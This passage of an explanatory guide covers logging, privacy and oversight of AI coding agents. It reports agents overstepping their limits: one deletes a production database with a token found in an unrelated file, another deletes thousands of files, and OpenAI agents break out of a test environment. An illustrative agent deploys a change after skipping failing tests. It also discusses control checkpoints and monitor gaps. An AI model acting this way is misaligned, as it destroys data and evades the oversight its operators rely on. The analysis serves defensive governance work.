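The shop can't assume that the model provider has another copy. Some providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, offer business customers zero-retention contracts, under which they generally don't store prompts and answers after returning a response. Companies want these contracts because a provider can't leak or hand over text it no longer has. But the contract also means that an auditor usually can't check the company's record against the provider's copy. Dai and colleagues could make that check only because the provider had kept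 its copies.

The shop might argue that the provider's copy was never "under its own control", so it had no duty to preserve it. That may be right about that copy, but if the shop is the provider of the applicant-ranking agent, Article 12 still requires the agent to be able to record its own events. The safe arrangement is for the harness to send each event to storage that the shop controls, with a retention period the shop has chosen.

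Customers can more easily make the mistake of deleting records themselves. Anthropic's hosted service keeps a session's history until somebody deletes it, so a routine script that deletes sessions after 90 days would remove a high-risk system's records three months too early.

### What a full log reveals

Auditors often want the fields that a privacy officer would rather not collect. TechTarget recommends recording who started each action, what they typed, what the model produced, how it reached its decision, and which tools and data it used. For the one-line edit on PAY-17, most of this is harmless. If the shop then asked the agent to find out why some payments still fail, the log could fill with customers' names, addresses and purchases, and might also include the password for the payment provider's system.

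The EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, requires companies to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. A legal duty to log gives the shop a strong reason to keep the applicant-ranking agent's records for six months, although Articles 19 and 26 make an exception where other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The shop has no such duty for PAY-17, so it would need another justification, such as investigating faults, and a retention period that fits it. The possibility of a future audit would be a weak reason to keep every customer's details for ten years.

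Logs also record employees' work in detail. The log for PAY-17 shows who delegated the ticket and how many minutes the approver took to answer. From a year of logs, a manager could work out who writes vague instructions, who approves without reading and who starts work late. An auditor needs some of this information after an accident, but employees who expect their manager to use it against them may move their instructions to private chats, where auditors won't find them.

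If the shop used AI to evaluate staff from these logs, that system could be high-risk even if the coding agent isn't. Annex III's list of high-risk systems includes those that monitor and evaluate workers' performance.

### Are fingerprints still personal data?

One proposed compromise is to delete the sensitive text and keep only its fingerprint, as Sharif's draft format does for inputs and outputs.

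In a 2014 opinion, the joint working party of European data protection authorities classed hashing, which produces such fingerprints, as pseudonymisation rather than anonymisation. Pseudonymisation replaces an identifier with a substitute. Under the GDPR, pseudonymised data is still personal data if somebody could reasonably use additional information to connect it to a person.

However, people can guess short inputs from their fingerprints. If the log contains the fingerprint of an eight-digit customer number, there are only 100 million possibilities, and a laptop that computes a million fingerprints a second can try them all in 100 seconds and find the match. SHA-256 doesn't prevent this, because the attacker never has to reverse it.

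A long email is much harder to guess from its fingerprint. But the entry containing the fingerprint may still include the employee's name, the time and the session number, which are personal data whatever happens to the email.

The shop can block guessing by adding a long random secret to each text before computing the fingerprint, so that anyone checking a guess needs the secret too. If the shop later destroys both the text and the secret, the fingerprint reveals almost nothing about the text, which protects privacy. But it is also nearly useless to an auditor, who can no longer check even a genuine copy of the text against it.

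Guessing can occasionally help the auditor. If the fingerprint of PAY-17's 10:09 test command was made without a secret, and the auditor knows everything in the command except which two of the 40 tests it skipped, there are 780 possible pairs to try. An auditor shouldn't have to rely on such luck. For most purposes, a separate encrypted store like the one Bindschaedler and colleagues use seems better, with a fixed deletion date and access limited to a few people.

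### What redaction costs the audit

Redaction removes selected details and leaves the rest readable. The cost depends on what replaces them.

Suppose an agent issues three refunds, and the shop's rule allows one per customer. If the software replaces every name with "[removed]", the auditor can't tell whether the refunds went to three different customers, and so can't check the rule. Consistent labels, such as "customer A" and "customer B", let the auditor check it without learning anybody's name. The shop then has to protect the list that connects labels to names, and the labelled log is still personal data while that list exists.

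The harness should remove passwords and access keys before writing the log, because an auditor almost never needs their values. But the auditor may well need to know which credential the agent used, so the harness could replace each value with a label such as "payment key 3". After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face had to establish which credentials the agents had touched, and a log with every key blanked out would have made that much harder.

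For most other details, the shop has to choose between redacting when it writes the log and redacting when somebody reads it. Redacting at writing protects people even if the log leaks, but a mistake is permanent. If an automatic filter mistook the names of the two failed tests for personal names and removed them, nobody could later show that the 10:09 run had skipped the same two tests. Redacting a copy for each reader preserves the evidence, but somebody has to guard the sensitive original.

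A redacted log should show where material was removed and give the general reason. Otherwise the reader can't tell redaction from deletion, and the organization may look as if it is hiding something.

### Who may read the log?

The AI Act gives access to public authorities, in varying degrees, and much less to the people an agent affects:

| Reader | What they can get |
|---|---|
| National market surveillance authority | The logs under the provider's control, on a reasoned request |
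| AI Office | Access to systems within its remit, copies of records, explanations and inspections of premises |
| Public body that protects fundamental rights | Documents it needs for its work, through the market surveillance authority |
| Person affected by a decision | In many Annex III cases, an explanation of the AI system's role; under the GDPR, a copy of their own personal data |

The European Union's 2026 regulation gives the AI Office unusually strong powers. Its officials can seal records during an inspection, and the Office can appoint outside auditors. A company that refuses to cooperate can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. But the Office mainly supervises AI systems from companies that also developed the underlying general-purpose model, so a national authority would usually supervise an agent the shop had built on someone else's model.

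The rejected applicant is in a weaker position. An explanation of the agent's role may come from the same company that the applicant suspects, and the applicant's own data won't show how the agent ranked everyone else. An anti-discrimination body can ask the market surveillance authority for more information, and the authority can request it from the provider or the deployer. The log can be obtained this way only if it still exists, so an applicant who suspects discrimination has good reason to complain within six months.

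Most people in the company who need the log need only part of it. The colleague reading PAY-17's card only needs a reliable test result. An engineer fixing the fault needs the commands and their output, and an auditor looking into the approval also needs the names. The shop could give the engineer a redacted copy and let the auditor open the original only for that ticket. Neither should be able to edit or delete the original, and the system should record each time somebody opens it, because an auditor with unrestricted access to a year of employees' prompts is also a privacy risk.

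## What can a record not do while the agent is working?

A complete, well-protected log doesn't stop a faulty change from going live. Suppose the new retry limit on PAY-17 prevents some customers from paying. The agent deploys it at 10:16, and nobody notices the problem until a colleague opens the card at 14:00. By then the fault has been live for 3 hours and 44 minutes. If it affects 30 customers an hour, 112 customers have been unable to pay.

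The log becomes useful at 14:00, when someone first looks. An engineer who finds the failed tests from 10:06 might fix the fault in ten minutes instead of an hour, but the log doesn't shorten the time before anyone looked.

Security specialists distinguish preventive controls, which act before an action takes effect, from detective controls, which help people notice it afterwards. Withholding the live service's password from the agent is a preventive control, and so is making the harness wait for a person's approval. Session logs, cards and audits are detective controls. Preventive controls can fail too. The shop required a person's approval for PAY-17, and the person gave it at 10:15.

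A control can also block the wrong action. Hermes, the agent from Nous Research, can keep a card open until the required checks have passed. But the agent on PAY-17 deployed at 10:16 and closed the card at 10:17, so Hermes would have blocked only the closing, a minute after the fault went live. To stop the deployment, the shop would have to require the same checks to pass before the agent could deploy.

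### Stopping a run from the board

In Symphony, the board is a brake as well as a record. At each check, Symphony reads the status of every ticket that has a running agent. What it does next depends on the result:

| Result of the check | Example | What Symphony does |
|---|---|---|
| An active status | In Progress | Lets the agent continue |
| A finished status | Cancelled | Stops the agent and deletes its workspace folder |
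| Any other status | Human Review | Stops the agent and keeps the folder |
| No answer from the tracker | An outage at Linear | Lets the agent continue and tries again at the next check |

With the default interval of 30 seconds, the agent keeps working for another 15 seconds on average after somebody moves its card.

A person in a hurry may well drag the card to Cancelled, which would delete files an auditor would want. A separate "Paused" status would stop the agent just as quickly and preserve the folder, as long as the team doesn't list "Paused" as an active or finished status.

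The last row of the table is the most worrying for anyone who relies on the board in an emergency. Symphony keeps its agents running when Linear fails, which is sensible because it runs up to ten at once by default, and a brief fault would otherwise interrupt them all. But during an hour's outage, nobody can stop an agent by moving its card. A company needs another way to stop its agents, such as shutting down the machine they run on, and should test it before an emergency.

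The board also gives people little chance to correct an agent without stopping it. Kotliarskyi and colleagues write that after their team began assigning work through tickets, it could no longer nudge agents mid-task, and some agents produced work that completely missed the point.

Stopping the agent doesn't reverse what it has already done. Moving PAY-17's card at 10:17 would have ended the run but left the faulty retry limit live. Somebody also has to be watching in order to stop the agent, and teams adopt Symphony largely so that people don't have to watch agents work.

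Symphony's specification lets each team decide whether agents must ask before they act. Its example of a high-trust setup approves commands and file changes automatically, so nobody would have had a chance to refuse the deployment on PAY-17.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

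The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it had a problem with a credential. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. A single request removed the production data and the backups stored with it. According to Crane, this took nine seconds, and Railway didn't require confirmation.

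Crane noticed the problem quickly enough to contact Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. There was also good evidence of what happened, because Crane and Railway both published the command the agent had run. None of this helped the rental companies on Saturday morning, when customers arrived to collect cars and the bookings from the previous three months were missing. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

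A task board wouldn't have helped either, because nobody can notice a deletion and move a card within nine seconds. Even a slower accident can do a lot of damage between two checks of the board. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At a steady pace, that is about 14,000 files in 30 seconds.

PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, and when Crane asked for an explanation afterwards, the agent listed the ones it had broken. Crane concluded that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing", which seems right. One of the rules the agent quoted prohibited destructive Git commands, which, read literally, doesn't cover deleting a storage volume. If the agent's token hadn't had permission to delete volumes, the request would have failed however the agent interpreted its instructions.

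Railway, the hosting company, restored all of the data after Crane's post, as Abdelwahab reports in the company's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers, while Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but Railway hadn't made the choice clear. On either account, the token allowed far more than its job required.

Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so users could undo them. Its API, the interface that programs use, deleted volumes immediately, and the agent had used the API. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that deletions through the API now have the same 48-hour delay.

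This delay makes detection much more useful. Crane noticed the problem within ten minutes, so with 48 hours to undo it, PocketOS would probably have lost very little. A record can limit the harm from an action if somebody reads it and responds before the harm becomes permanent. But some actions cause permanent harm immediately. The shop can restore PAY-17's old retry limit in a minute or two, but it can't unsend an email that reveals a customer's address.

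### Deciding and logging before the action

A company can join prevention to record-keeping by placing a checkpoint between the agent's request and the action. For the deployment on PAY-17, it would work like this:

1. The model requests the deployment, and the harness sends the request to the checkpoint instead of carrying it out.
2. The checkpoint compares the request with the shop's rules and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide.
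3. The checkpoint logs the request and the decision.
4. If the decision is to allow the deployment, the harness carries it out and logs the result.

The harness logs the approval before it deploys. If the software crashes between the two steps, the log contains an approved deployment with no result, and an auditor knows to check whether it happened. If the harness deployed first, a crash could leave a live deployment with no log entry.

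The checkpoint can only enforce the rules it has. If the shop's only rule had been that a person must approve each deployment, the checkpoint would have let PAY-17 through at 10:16, because a person had approved it a minute earlier. A rule that all 40 tests must pass on the version being deployed would have blocked it, provided the checkpoint got the results from the test system rather than the agent's summary.

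Nian and colleagues argue that only software acting during a run can both observe live actions and create protected evidence of them. But they describe two existing systems, AgentSpec and AGrail, that can block an agent's actions while storing the history only in memory. A company that wants both blocking and a lasting record should check that a product provides both.

Before a tool call runs, Aegis extracts the text from the call's arguments, scans it for signs of risk and applies the company's policies. It can allow the call, block it or send it to a human reviewer. It also writes signed, hash-chained log entries.

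In tests, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay stayed within 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. It blocked all 48 attacks and raised false alarms on six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%).

Aegis adds negligible delay, but its perfect score against attacks is weak evidence because the researchers selected the attacks. Even if the 48 had been a random sample of real attacks, the true miss rate could still be around 6%, and a hand-picked set can't support even that estimate. The attacks included planted instructions and data theft, whereas the agents at PocketOS and on PAY-17 caused harm while trying to finish ordinary work. Aegis might catch such mistakes, but the test doesn't show how many. Nian and colleagues conclude only that such checkpoints are practical, not that they make agents safe.

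The false-alarm rate also sounds better than it might feel in use, because it applies to each call and an agent can make many calls in a session. If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in a session with 60 harmless calls is:

1 − 0.988^60 ≈ 0.52

So about half of such sessions would have an unnecessary interruption. The harmless calls in the test were also fairly mild, such as database queries and file reads. An agent that regularly deploys software or issues refunds could cause more false alarms, as the banking agents did in the tests by Kekatos and colleagues.

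Waiting for human approval takes far longer than running the software's checks. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) describes another checkpoint with a hash-chained log. In one set of its tests, the checks and log entries took at most 0.008% of the total time of a round of work, not counting time spent waiting for a person. On PAY-17, if the harness requested approval at 10:10 and got it at 10:15, the wait was about 36,000 times Aegis's median delay. This is a good reason to require approval only for the few actions that could do serious harm.

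*Mandato* (2026) proposes a similar checkpoint, with a plan to measure how long people take to confirm an action and how often they abandon the request. Both figures would be useful, because people who find approvals tiresome will probably look for ways to avoid them.

A company also has to decide what happens when the checkpoint breaks down. *Mandato*'s checkpoint is meant to fail closed, so no action goes through while it is out of order. *Mandato* proposes to test this by restarting the checkpoint and cutting off its decision service during use, then comparing its log with the calls that reached the other end. The target is a log entry for every call, but there are no results yet.

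Symphony does the opposite and lets its agents keep working when it can't read the board. Neither choice suits every action. If a failed checkpoint blocked every file edit, a small fault could halt a whole team's work for little benefit. Failing closed makes more sense for deployments and deletions, which can usually wait an hour.

### Reviewing the log within minutes

A company that doesn't want to delay every action can review the log soon afterwards, while the agent is still working. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI has an AI reviewer read the recent activity of its internal Codex agents at the end of each turn and at each compaction. If the reviewer flags something, a second AI agent investigates in more detail. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all internal deployments in which models use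 tools, as one of several layers of protection.

OpenAI is also moving towards reviews at most 30 minutes apart, which would help with long turns. Symphony, for example, lets a single turn run for up to an hour by default, so a reviewer who waited for the turn to end could learn about a deployment almost an hour after it happened.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in a September 2026 case, OpenAI's monitoring flagged a problem within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going. With the same timings on PAY-17, someone would have begun reviewing the deployment by 10:34. At 30 customers an hour, nine would have been unable to pay by then, compared with 112 by 14:00. The reviewer would still have had to recognise that skipping two failed tests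 was a problem, and the shop would still have had to fix the fault.

OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the July intrusion with its new monitoring in place. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran the replay. The September case is better evidence because it was live, although one success doesn't show how often the monitoring misses something.

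An alert also does little good if people decide not to act on it. According to OpenAI's incident report, on-call staff investigated an alert about the evaluation on 27 June 2026 and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face, in which they had exploited a separate flaw, only after a new alert on 19 July and further investigation on 20 July.

OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also developing software that would end an evaluation if nobody responds. These rules seem worth copying because an engineer no longer needs to be certain of a problem before stopping the run.

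Some monitors can act without waiting for a person. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one that can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if it was a false alarm. Such a review can prevent later actions but not the one that triggered it, so it would be useful against an agent that does harm over many steps. At PocketOS, a single request did all the damage, so a review even one minute later would have helped only if Railway had allowed the deletion to be undone.

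### Do records deter agents?

A log can help prevent careless work by people, because they tend to be more careful when they know somebody will check what they did. If the person approving PAY-17 knows that the log will show their name, they have a reason to read the test output first, since a careless approval could damage their reputation or get them fired.

The agent has no job to lose, and a reprimand would not affect its later sessions unless somebody put it in the prompt. An agent might still be more careful if its instructions mentioned the log, perhaps because it learned from text written by people who are more careful when they know a log is kept. But the instructions would be causing that effect, and the shop would need to test it before relying on it.

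Records mostly improve agents' behaviour through the changes people make after reading them. At PocketOS, the evidence of one deletion led Railway to change its API within about a week. After reading the log for PAY-17, the shop could stop the agent from deploying unless all 40 tests have passed, and add a rule about skipped tests to its standing instructions. Kotliarskyi and colleagues did something similar with Symphony. When an agent's work was not good enough, they improved the guardrails, tests and documentation instead of correcting the result by hand.

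Developers can also use records to change the model. OpenAI made new tests from failures it had observed during internal use, and trained the model to follow instructions better over long tasks. The shop can't retrain a model it rents, but it can tell the developer what happened.

The shop should start with permissions, because they limit what the agent can do even if the model ignores its instructions. A new instruction is easier to add, but the agent can misread it or lose it during compaction. Training can make a behaviour less common without eliminating it, and the shop would have to wait for a new model.

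All these changes depend on somebody reading the log and acting on it. If the shop reviews its logs once a month, an agent could skip failing tests on dozens of other tickets before anyone changes its permissions.
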